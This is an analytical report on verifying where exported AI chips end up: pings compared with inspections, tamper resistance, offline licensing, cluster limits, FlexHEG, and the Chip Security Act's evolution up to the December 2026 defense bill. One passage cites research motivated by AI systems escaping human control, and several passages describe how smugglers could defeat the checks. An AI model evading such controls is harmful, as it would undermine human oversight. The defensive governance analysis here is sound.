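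Every inspection requires staff and travel, so doubling the number of inspections roughly doubles the cost. Most of the spending on pings is upfront, for software and landmark servers, and checking one more chip costs almost nothing. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The cost of pings could change whether they or inspections find diverted chips for less money. Here is a rough calculation, with invented figures for the share of chips flagged and the cost of an inspection. Suppose pings cost $1 million and flag only 1 percent of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That is 4,660 chips, at about $215 each. If an inspection costs $10,000, inspectors must find an average of 47 diverted chips per visit to match that cost per chip. Random visits would rarely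 find that many, because most customers are presumably honest. If pings instead cost $10 million and flag the same share, inspectors need to find an average of fewer than five chips per visit, which is less than one eight-GPU server holds.

So it is possible to make inspections win on paper, and CSET's ranges evidently didn't extend that far. The comparison is most sensitive to these assumptions:

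- **How well inspectors choose sites.** A visit to an honest company finds nothing, while one visit to the right warehouse could reveal thousands of missing chips. Good intelligence makes inspections much cheaper per chip found.
- **How many chips can answer pings.** The signing function that CSET would use isn't on every controlled chip, as the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) points out. An inspector can count older chips just as easily as new ones.
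- **What the ping system costs.** CSET's figures for the number of landmark servers run from 39 to 500. The cost also depends on how the chips sign their replies. Signing in ordinary software is cheapest but least secure, and signing in new hardware is most secure but can't cover chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.
- **What counts as detection.** A missing reply doesn't prove smuggling. If only confirmed cases count, the price of pings has to include the follow-up.

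A smuggler has to fool each inspection separately, but a technique for extracting signing keys might work on every chip of the same model. Tee and Happel consider such extraction possible for someone with physical access. Pings could then suddenly stop detecting smuggled chips and provide false reassurance instead.

CSET's ranking is still plausible, since visits seem unlikely to compete with pings for routine checks on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. But the ranking is about cost per chip detected, and Feldgoise also told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations. For example, they can't show who is using a chip. The researchers expect location checks to raise smugglers' costs and deter some of them, but they can't say how much smuggling either method would deter. Feldgoise called the exact amount "unknowable".

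### Methods that could be ready within a year

In their report for IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be in place in about a year without many more government staff, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, but they don't expect even that to make up the shortfall.

They suggest checking location through on-site inspections for high-risk exports, video inspections as a cheaper substitute, and delay-based checks (pings) for near-real-time information. To check customers, they suggest that exporters use specialized software to search corporate filings for hidden owners and links to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that face special license requirements. These searches help before a sale but can't monitor what happens afterward.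 Exporters could also check whether the declared use fits the customer's actual business, which might have raised questions about the oversized orders in the Super Micro case.

IAPS includes video and CSET rejects it, but they apply different standards. CSET asked which methods a company should be able to rely on to satisfy BIS. For IAPS, Avellar and Grunewald think a method is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can beat it. By that standard, video is useful as an extra check, but accepting it as the only check would be a mistake.

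BIS could carry out the checks itself, exporters could do them voluntarily or as a condition of export, or BIS could accredit independent auditors. No accreditation system exists yet. Auditors would add staff that BIS doesn't have. They would also have less reason than a chip seller to overlook a good customer's missing servers, provided the customer couldn't hire a more lenient auditor.

### Inspecting after an alert

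Inspections are most useful when something has already gone wrong. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters in 2025 that BIS had "no idea" which chips to investigate first once they were overseas. Location checks would at least separate the chips that smugglers very probably haven't moved from those that need a closer look. Avellar and Grunewald recommend pings as the routine check, followed by a video or on-site inspection when the results look odd.

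An alert also makes the visit harder to fake. If 50 of a data center's 2,000 registered GPUs have stopped replying while the rest reply promptly, the inspector can arrive with the serial numbers of those 50 and ask to see each one. If some are broken or in storage, the operator can show them, and the inspector can close the case. If the operator says they work, the inspector can have them switched on and check that they sign a fresh challenge.

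The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, proposes periodic on-site audits for sites with no internet connection. Auditors would do better to vary the dates and choose the machines on arrival, so that the audits aren't predictable.

Inspectors also need to act quickly, because a shell company may be gone by the time they arrive. A ping system could produce far more alerts than BIS has the staff to investigate, so the agency would have to start with sites where many chips stopped responding at once.

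## Tamper resistance and controls built into the chip

A chip's signature on a ping reply or an inventory entry is only as trustworthy as the protection around its private key. The firmware needs protection too, since anyone who replaces it may be able to make the real chip sign false statements. Recent Nvidia GPUs have good defenses against software attacks. Nvidia promises much less against a skilled attacker with the chip in a laboratory, which matters because smugglers have physical access to the chips. Researchers have proposed stronger protection, along with controls that would slow or disable chips held by unauthorized users. Most of these proposals are years from use.

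### The key, secure boot and the root of trust

All the other features depend on a unique key in the silicon. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused into each Blackwell GPU and each GPU of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The key stops one chip from passing as another. Firmware can't add such a key to a chip that left the factory without one. An owner could attach a separate security chip with its own key, but the signature would identify the security chip rather than the GPU, and a smuggler might be able to remove the security chip and leave it behind.

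Secure boot protects the firmware. Each time a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed the firmware and refuses to run firmware that isn't signed by Nvidia. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. Many devices also have rollback protection, which rejects old firmware even if its signature is genuine. Without it, an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw.

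Secure boot also determines who can add new features. A government or an outside laboratory can write firmware for location checks, but an Nvidia GPU won't run it without Nvidia's signature.

The hardware root of trust makes the first check. Each piece of software in a computer can check the next one before starting it, but the chain has to begin with something that no earlier piece has checked. Nvidia puts this root on the GPU die, where it verifies the chip's identity and firmware. Designers make the root unchangeable to stop attackers from rewriting it, so a serious mistake in it may require a new chip. Other companies could build on OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are open-source root-of-trust designs that outsiders can examine.

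These defenses are weaker against physical attacks. Some attacks disturb a running device so that it accepts firmware it should reject. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says that designers can make this harder, for example by repeating important checks, but it doesn't consider secure boot completely resistant to physical tampering.

### Attestation and confidential computing

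In remote attestation, a GPU produces a signed report on its identity, firmware and settings, and a remote verifier checks the report against known good values. NVIDIA offers attestation software that confirms a GPU is genuine and running authentic firmware. Attestation protects the verifier from being misled about the chip's state, but it can't force the chip's owner to provide a report.

Both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can attest, so Fleet Intelligence's reported lack of signed statements for older chips is probably a software limitation. Nvidia may be able to extend the feature to H100s and H200s. Chips with no key or root of trust would need new hardware.

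Confidential computing protects data and code while the chip is processing them. It runs the work in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The GPU encrypts what it sends to the CPU and shuts off debugging connections that might expose a customer's data. Confidential computing needs a compatible Intel or AMD CPU and a GPU with hardware that supports it. NVIDIA tested it on Blackwell GPUs with Qwen 3.5, a Chinese AI model, and found little loss of speed.

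Nvidia extended the feature between its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Hopper supports either one GPU or a group of eight, but traffic between the eight is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described multi-GPU support as something Nvidia planned for the future, which was already out of date. The paper's larger point still holds, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of GPUs.

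A regulator could use confidential computing to learn what software a data center ran without seeing the company's model or data. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the owner can still run other software without the protection. Confidential computing can support an honest company's account of its work, but it can't force a dishonest company to provide one.

Nvidia also designed the feature to protect cloud customers from the company that operates the machine, which usually has a reputation to lose. In a smuggling case, the attacker is the owner, who has unlimited time alone with the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur list basic physical attacks among the threats the design addresses but explicitly exclude sophisticated ones. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's design, found the system proprietary and hard to inspect, so outsiders can't easily judge how large the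 remaining gap in protection is.

### Enclosures and the FIPS 140-3 levels

An enclosure is a physical barrier around a chip, a circuit board or a whole server. Engineers distinguish three kinds of protection:

- **Tamper-evident** designs show that someone has broken in. A numbered seal is a simple example.
- **Tamper-resistant** designs make breaking in slower and more expensive.
- **Tamper-responding** designs detect a break-in and act on it, usually by erasing the secret keys.

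FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. NIST, which publishes it, requires federal departments to use it when they design or buy such devices. The standard has four levels. The physical requirements below combine the summaries in Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* and AMD's *Physical Security*.

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
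| 2 | Evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Detection and response at openings, numbered seals, and either protection against abnormal operating conditions or testing under them |
| 4 | Detection and response around the entire enclosure, plus built-in protection against abnormal conditions and fault attacks |

The levels are based mainly on the difference between tamper evidence and tamper response. Tamper resistance has no level of its own, but a device needs more of it to pass at the higher levels.

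The standard was written for key-storing devices, which are much easier to enclose than AI chips. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four products with the top rating, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of these products, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. They think national governments can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

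That cost per device matters a great deal for smuggling. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack costs $10 million to develop and $500 per chip to apply. A smuggler with 100 chips would pay a total of $100,500 per chip, far more than an H100 is worth, while a network with 100,000 chips would pay $600 per chip. An attack that is too expensive for a small smuggler could therefore be a minor expense for a large one, unless each chip requires a lot of new work.

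Heat makes the barrier harder to design because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which the barrier has to let out without letting tools in. Enclosing a whole rack is easier because the barrier doesn't have to fit tightly around each chip, but a technician may have to open it whenever something fails. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so the rack can keep working after a few failures. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to examine and access to more chips if they break in.

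Seals and cameras are the easiest protections to retrofit. They suit a known data center, where an inspector can return and look for damage. A seal on a smuggled server achieves little, because inspectors won't be able to check it.

A tamper-responding enclosure detects and responds to tampering without an inspector. It might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls and a battery to keep the sensors running without external power. Another design derives the secret key from the enclosure's physical properties, so that breaking the wall destroys the key. It needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, while active sensors can react in milliseconds.

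Erasing the key stops a chip from signing anything, but someone who only wants its computing power may not care. To make the chip worthless, the tamper response has to disable it permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe a mechanism that delivers an electrical surge, which could be added to existing boards, and microscopic switches throughout the chip, which would require a new chip design.

### Offline licensing

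Offline licensing would turn the chip's security features into a control on its use. RAND, a US research organization, studied the idea in 2024 as a possible condition for exempting some chips from the controls under 3A090 and 4A090. A chip would need a license from a regulator or manufacturer to keep working at full speed. It would work roughly like this:

1. The chip starts with a usage allowance, which shrinks as it works.
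2. Before the allowance runs out, the owner requests another license for that chip.
3. The licensing authority decides whether the chip still qualifies and signs the license.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key that it already holds and increases its allowance.
5. If no valid license arrives in time, the chip slows down.

According to Ansari's summary, RAND's version would limit an unlicensed GPU to 1 percent of its normal performance. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to activate features in processors they own.

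"Offline" means the chip needs no internet connection. The owner can bring in the license on a storage device, so the method could work in secure facilities where chips can't answer pings. The authority still has to decide whether to renew the license. It might ask for a recent location check or an inspection report, and it could stop issuing licenses for chips it believes are in China.

A firmware update could add a basic licensing check to chips that already have secure boot, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. The H100 appears to have all of these, and the update might take about a year. The check would share the weaknesses of the chip's firmware protection, so someone able to load altered firmware could remove it.

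Stronger versions need new hardware. One design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential circuit, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The drawback is that the blocks would be exposed all over the chip, with no single barrier around them.

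A cheaper approach is to measure use with the performance counters already on the chip. Ansari considers this the weakest option because firmware can access the counters and their designers meant them for finding bugs. Nvidia also turns off the counters on its current chips when confidential computing is fully active, since they might reveal what a customer is doing. A licensing system would need a protected way to read them.

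With a three-month license, a smuggled chip may work for up to three months after the authority stops renewing it. A one-week license would shorten that period, but every honest operator would have to renew 52 times a year.

### Limits on linking chips into clusters

Companies train large AI models on clusters, groups of chips that exchange huge amounts of data. Limiting that exchange could leave a chip useful for smaller jobs but poorly suited to a very large cluster. RAND's Fixed Set proposal would let each chip communicate quickly with a preapproved group of chips and only slowly with everything else.

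According to Ansari, BIS has asked for public comment on a limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second for data moving between a group of chips and anything outside it. The fast links on an H100 carry about 900 gigabytes per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a group of 128 chips whose outside connection would carry enough data for them to answer users' questions, but too little for them to take an efficient part in a larger training run.

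One way to enforce a fixed group is encryption. Each chip encrypts what it sends, and only approved members have the keys to read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing cost by multiplying the data rate by the work needed to encrypt each byte, then dividing by the chip's total capacity. For an H100's fast links, assuming 75 operations per byte, that gives:

(900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3.4%

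Losing 3.4% of computing capacity seems tolerable for a security feature, though a company running 100,000 chips would notice losing the equivalent of 3,400. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce the loss.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with physical access to a data center could limit bandwidth with small changes to existing technology. This helps at a cooperative site but does little about a smuggled chip, which would need a built-in limit. Ansari rates limits on equipment outside the chip as achievable in the near term and limits built into the chip as speculative.

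Progress in AI training also weakens the idea. Some newer methods need far less communication, and startups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Leading models are much larger, so a 1-gigabyte limit might still slow their training. But Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would block the largest training runs while allowing legitimate scientific computing, so a regulator would have to guess.

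### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It combines a tamper-responding enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small security computer that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against a set of rules. The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

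In one version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can then identify the other chips involved, keep signed records and block forbidden work. It could report to a regulator that a company had stayed below a computing limit without revealing what the company was training. To enforce export controls, it could stop the chip if there was no proof that it was near an approved landmark.

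When chips pass results back and forth, a tally of the computing work behind a model can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. The correct total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. The list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small for a modern data center.

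Companies could try to hide earlier work by importing its results as ordinary data. The guarantee processor would therefore have to log outside data for an auditor or delay it, and either would inconvenience honest users.

Petrie and Aarne's preferred retrofit is to replace the network card, which connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the cluster. The card already handles traffic between servers, and outside engineers could work on it without redesigning the GPU. But it could monitor less than a processor on the chip could, and it would need its own protection because an attacker might separate it from the GPU it monitors.

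One rough guess is that buyers might accept an added cost of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases and perhaps 5 percent to satisfy a regulation. Nobody has a price for a finished system yet.

### Development times and feasibility

The published estimates cover different stages of the work:

- Petrie and Aarne expect a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers to take one to three years.
- Scher and Thiergart think one form of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips.
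- Petrie and Aarne expect deployment of FlexHEG within two to four years if it proves easy to fit to current machines, by firmware or by retrofit.
- For FlexHEG built into new chips, they estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.
- Ansari cites a CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, followed by four years for them to spread, or 5.5 to 8 years in all.

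The last two estimates roughly agree, but they share the assumption that a major chipmaker is already working on the problem. They also describe when older chips would become unimportant for advanced AI, and even then an H100 without the new features could be worth smuggling for less demanding work.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is much less advanced than a processor that controls all the chip's data. Ansari's April 2026 review still placed FlexHEG among mechanisms that need research and development. A full system in 2027 now looks very unlikely, though a firmware feature or better seals could come sooner.

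Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. Physical inspection was currently deployable, and software-based location checks were near-term. Hardware off-switches needed more research, as did confidential computing strong enough for regulators to rely on. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings are a reasonable guide to relative readiness, but Nvidia or a government may have unpublished work that is further along.

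In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but expect people will be able to get around the hardware methods until there is substantial progress. Engineers still need well-tested, open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and chipmakers have to adopt them. Inspectors also need a reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Some existing chips may be too insecure to fix and would have to be replaced.

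*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about timing. It suggests that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would involve installing special hardware and building a data center that all sides trusted. Its forecast differs from that of Baker and colleagues mostly in emphasis, because both depend on work that still has to be done.

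Physical protection may be the slowest part to develop. Experts can analyze a published cryptographic method mathematically, but tests of an enclosure can only cover the attacks that testers think of. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that commercial products are often inadequate because chipmakers hurry to release them and buyers can't judge their security.

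Someone could also sabotage devices during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine one in every thousand finished devices. Assuming inspectors can recognize a compromised device, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one if 1,000 were compromised (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and more than a 99 percent chance if 5,000 were.

Most of this research concerns treaties between rival governments, which could spend enormous sums on cheating. Export enforcement can start with weaker tamper resistance. A firmware-based location check with imperfect key protection could still catch a reseller who has no laboratory to extract the key.

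### The risk of being able to disable a chip

A stolen chip is worth less to a thief if it stops working, and a diverted GPU is worth less to a smuggler if its license expires after a few weeks. Such controls could deter smuggling even when investigators never find the chip, which is an advantage over location checks. But they work only if the buyer can't remove them. If smugglers can remove them easily, they get working chips, while honest customers still face the risk of a mistaken shutdown.

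A fleet's owner may be able to afford losing a few chips to faulty sensors. If they destroyed 0.1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips each year, at about $25,000 per chip, the annual loss would be $2.5 million. A failure at the licensing authority would be far more serious. If it lost its signing key or couldn't issue new licenses before the old ones expired, all 100,000 chips could slow down at once. Anyone who stole the key could license every smuggled chip.

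Several authorities could share the power to sign. If any three of five had to approve, the system would survive the loss of two keys, and a thief would need to steal three. No single government could cut off everyone else's chips, but the rule wouldn't reassure a country that expected three of the five to act together. Ansari considers this political problem a bigger obstacle to remote disabling than the engineering, because many governments would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their computers.

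*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping FlexHEG's tamper response separate from its guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. This would remove one route for sabotage. The processor could still block the chip if the owner failed to install a required update, so the people who approve updates would have considerable power.

Petrie and Aarne also consider a guaranteed minimum level of performance that no later rule could take away. A high minimum would keep smuggled chips useful, while a very low one would give the owner little more protection than if the chip had an off-switch. A security flaw in the guaranteed part would be hard to fix, because the guarantee only holds if nobody can change that part without the owner's cooperation.

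Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip by degrees. They are mainly concerned about AI systems that escape human control, but they argue that a full shutdown would disrupt harmless work and create a single point of failure. They tested limits on parts of the chip's memory system in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data center GPU. Cutting a shared memory cache to one eighth of its capacity slowed the processing of a user's prompt by about 80 percent but barely affected how fast the answer was written. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond mostly slowed the writing of the answer instead.

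The added circuits would be tiny, but the limits have to be built into new chips. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the hardware, and they leave open who should decide when to slow a chip. Gradual control would make a mistaken order less damaging, but a smuggler might accept a slower GPU. Someone would also still have to protect the authority to give the order.

The Chip Security Act text in the December 2026 defense bill excludes kill switches and required hardware changes. Any security mechanism under it would have to use the keys, secure boot and firmware that chips already have, unless chipmakers chose to add more.

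## The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing that nobody has diverted them to China or another restricted country. The Commerce Department would choose the method, which could range from a software ping to a site visit. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version on 8 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Since then the sponsors have doubled the time Commerce has to act and made some of the department's duties optional. Chipmakers' trade groups still think the bill's requirements are excessive, while some people worried about smuggling think they are too weak.

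### The timetable in the June 2026 amendment

Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who leads the House bill, rewrote it in June 2026 as a proposed addition to the annual defense bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the deadlines for Commerce run from the day the act becomes law:

1. **At once:** start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs, in consultation with other departments, industry, researchers and the public.
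2. **Within 210 days:** report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose.
3. **Within 270 days:** publish proposed rules.
4. **Within one year:** issue a final rule and require a mechanism for covered chips sent to, or transferred within, any foreign country.
5. **Within two years, then yearly for three more:** assess whether the mechanisms need enhancements.
6. **Within two years of finishing an assessment:** require the enhancements, if it chooses to.

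If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027, the proposed rules on 27 September 2027 and the final rule at the end of 2027. Commerce could wait until the end of 2028 to finish its first assessment of enhancements, and until the end of 2030 to require any.

In the first year, Commerce would have 60 days to turn its report into proposed rules and another 95 to take comments and finalize the rules. Most of this work would probably fall to BIS, which is already short of resources. If Commerce missed a deadline, no default requirement would take effect in the meantime.

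Commerce would also have a lot of control over how much it had to do. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress. If the department recommended little in its July report, it could therefore justify a weak rule in December. The techniques must also be "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, so a method that first worked six months later might be excluded until the enhancement stage.

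The June amendment covers diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce adds. If a company licensed to install a GPU in Malaysia moved it to Thailand, it might violate the license, but a mechanism that missed the move could still meet the standard. This makes the requirement easier to satisfy with pings, which would only have to rule out the restricted countries. But a smuggler's warehouse in Thailand might attract no attention until the chips left for China.

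### The mechanisms Commerce could accept

The amendment's definition of a chip security mechanism includes four options:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- Periodic company attestations that all the chips are accounted for
- Ping-based location verification, using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware
- Other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern

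Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a written assurance from a large American cloud company in London but demand pings and inspections from a new reseller in Malaysia. This would focus effort where the risk is highest, provided Commerce could tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones.

A company attestation would have to come from a firm headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another firm that Commerce considers reliable. An American company or its subsidiary would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, so it could not sell its servers and then vouch for the buyer. The bill is less clear about foreign firms, because this requirement mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries.

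The act would therefore allow some methods that did not meet CSET's criteria. Commerce could accept only physical inspections and pings, the two methods that did, but it could also write a rule that relied heavily on inventories and attestations. Either rule would satisfy the act, but the two would differ greatly in how hard they made smuggling.

The Center for AI Safety presents this flexibility as an advantage because audits can cover offline sites. But an ordinary commercial data center could answer pings, so the need to cover offline sites doesn't justify letting it rely on a yearly inventory.

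The requirement would apply mainly to data center products in the controlled categories described earlier. Foundries such as TSMC would not have to provide mechanisms for chips that other companies designed. Commerce would have to explain how its rules would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad, since those laws could cover location reports.

The new rules also would not apply to chips in the United States. A smuggler could buy chips there, where the act requires no mechanism, and ship them out without telling anyone. The shipment would still be illegal, but Commerce would have no foreign address to check the chips against. The Houston case involving Alan Hao Hsu shows that smugglers operate from inside the country.

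Chips already abroad are another partial gap. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that software-based checks could in principle locate Nvidia GPUs that customers have already received. But the amendment would require a mechanism when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a GPU that stayed with its owner in Singapore might not need one. Commerce could try to check that GPU under a separate power to verify who owns exported chips and where they are.

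### Records, failed checks and the competitiveness waiver

Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current end user. It could demand this information from almost anyone in the supply chain, including designers, manufacturers, sellers, distributors and the people responsible for a chip's physical security. Cotton's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let Commerce demand it only from companies with an export license or other authorization. The later text is stronger on this point because a chip may pass through several companies that never applied for a license.

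But the record is optional, which could be a serious weakness because pings have to be checked against a registry. Without one, Commerce would depend on each seller to keep its own list current through every resale, an arrangement smugglers already exploit.

The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. Companies would first have a reasonable time to investigate or repair the problem. This delay would spare BIS many of the false alarms that slow connections cause.

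The June amendment has a way out if tracking puts American companies at a disadvantage. Commerce would compare foreign and American AI chips every year, and could waive any of the act's requirements if it found all of the following:

- The mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
- Existing export powers have not dealt adequately with foreign chips that escape the requirements.

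A waiver might be plausible if, for example, customers in the Gulf were replacing Nvidia GPUs with large numbers of untracked Chinese chips. Commerce would have to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis, but it would not need Congress's approval. These conditions look demanding, but an administration sympathetic to a waiver would be judging its own evidence.

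### How the duties changed between versions

Cotton's bill of May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text dated 15 July, extended the deadline to a year and added a list of acceptable mechanisms. The table compares these two versions with the June 2026 amendment.

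| Provision | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| What the mechanism verifies | Location | Location | Whether the chip went illegally to a destination of concern |
| Companies' reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Commerce may require reports of failed checks |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
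| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver for foreign competition | None | Yes, with seven days' notice | Yes, with 30 days' notice |

The biggest concession is probably that Commerce may, but no longer must, require stronger mechanisms that it considers appropriate. Under the May 2025 bill, if Commerce decided that better tamper resistance was appropriate, the department had to require it within two years of the assessment. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce could reach the same conclusion without having to act on it. The later versions also put more emphasis on incentives for companies to adopt such features voluntarily.

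The May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act required companies with export authorizations to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The June 2026 version lets Commerce decide whether to require reports. If it does, a company could have to report a failed check even with no other sign of wrongdoing.

The waiver became harder to use in some respects. The July 2025 draft would have required Commerce to first issue a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Commerce could then have waived the act's requirements if that rule hadn't solved the problem. The June 2026 version no longer requires that rule, but it adds the national security test and 23 more days of notice.

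In March 2026, between those two drafts, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own text. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main requirement, which already had the one-year deadline and the focus on destinations of concern. It required Commerce to provide for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version replaced that phrase with a condition that the requirement match Commerce's own recommendations. Critics of a weak rule could have used the March wording to argue that a stronger rule was practicable, but under the June version Commerce could reply that it had never recommended one.

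### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave the effort new urgency. It reports that the committee approved the bill by voice vote, but Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the result as 42–0. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said exporters needed confidence that their chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

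Supporters outside Congress included several conservative groups. FDD Action urged members to vote for the bill in its *Action Alert* (2026), sent the day before the committee met. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) called the bill a practical way to find out where advanced chips go. Huizenga also presented the bill as supporting the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which helped him appeal to Republicans wary of new regulation.

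A bill with that much support can still run out of time, so sponsors often try to attach such measures to the defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Huizenga's June amendment was one such attempt. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three chip measures to the defense bill. But in November the Chip Security Act was still only being considered for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America.

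Opponents of the Chip Security Act had reason to think they could keep it out of the defense bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the bill. Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (November 2026) urged lawmakers to leave the new chip measures out too, to avoid harming the industry.

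The politics changed within a few weeks. Lawmakers were already questioning how Nvidia chips reached China when they learned of a past relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress he hadn't shared sensitive information. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the chip bills for inclusion shortly before leading a hearing with Huang, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

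On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. It combines the bill the committee reported in June with the one the House passed on 22 July. It includes the Chip Security Act, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

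*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the Chip Security Act provisions as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. The negotiators may also have changed the Chip Security Act, so a company preparing to comply would be safer checking the December text for its deadlines, waiver and list of mechanisms than relying on the June amendment. McGuire also said the defense bill would have the Commerce Department require a license for remote access to AI chips, which location checks can't control.

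Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the bill as early as that week. On 9 December, The Business Times said Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days. None of the act's deadlines will start until both chambers pass the negotiated bill and the president signs it.

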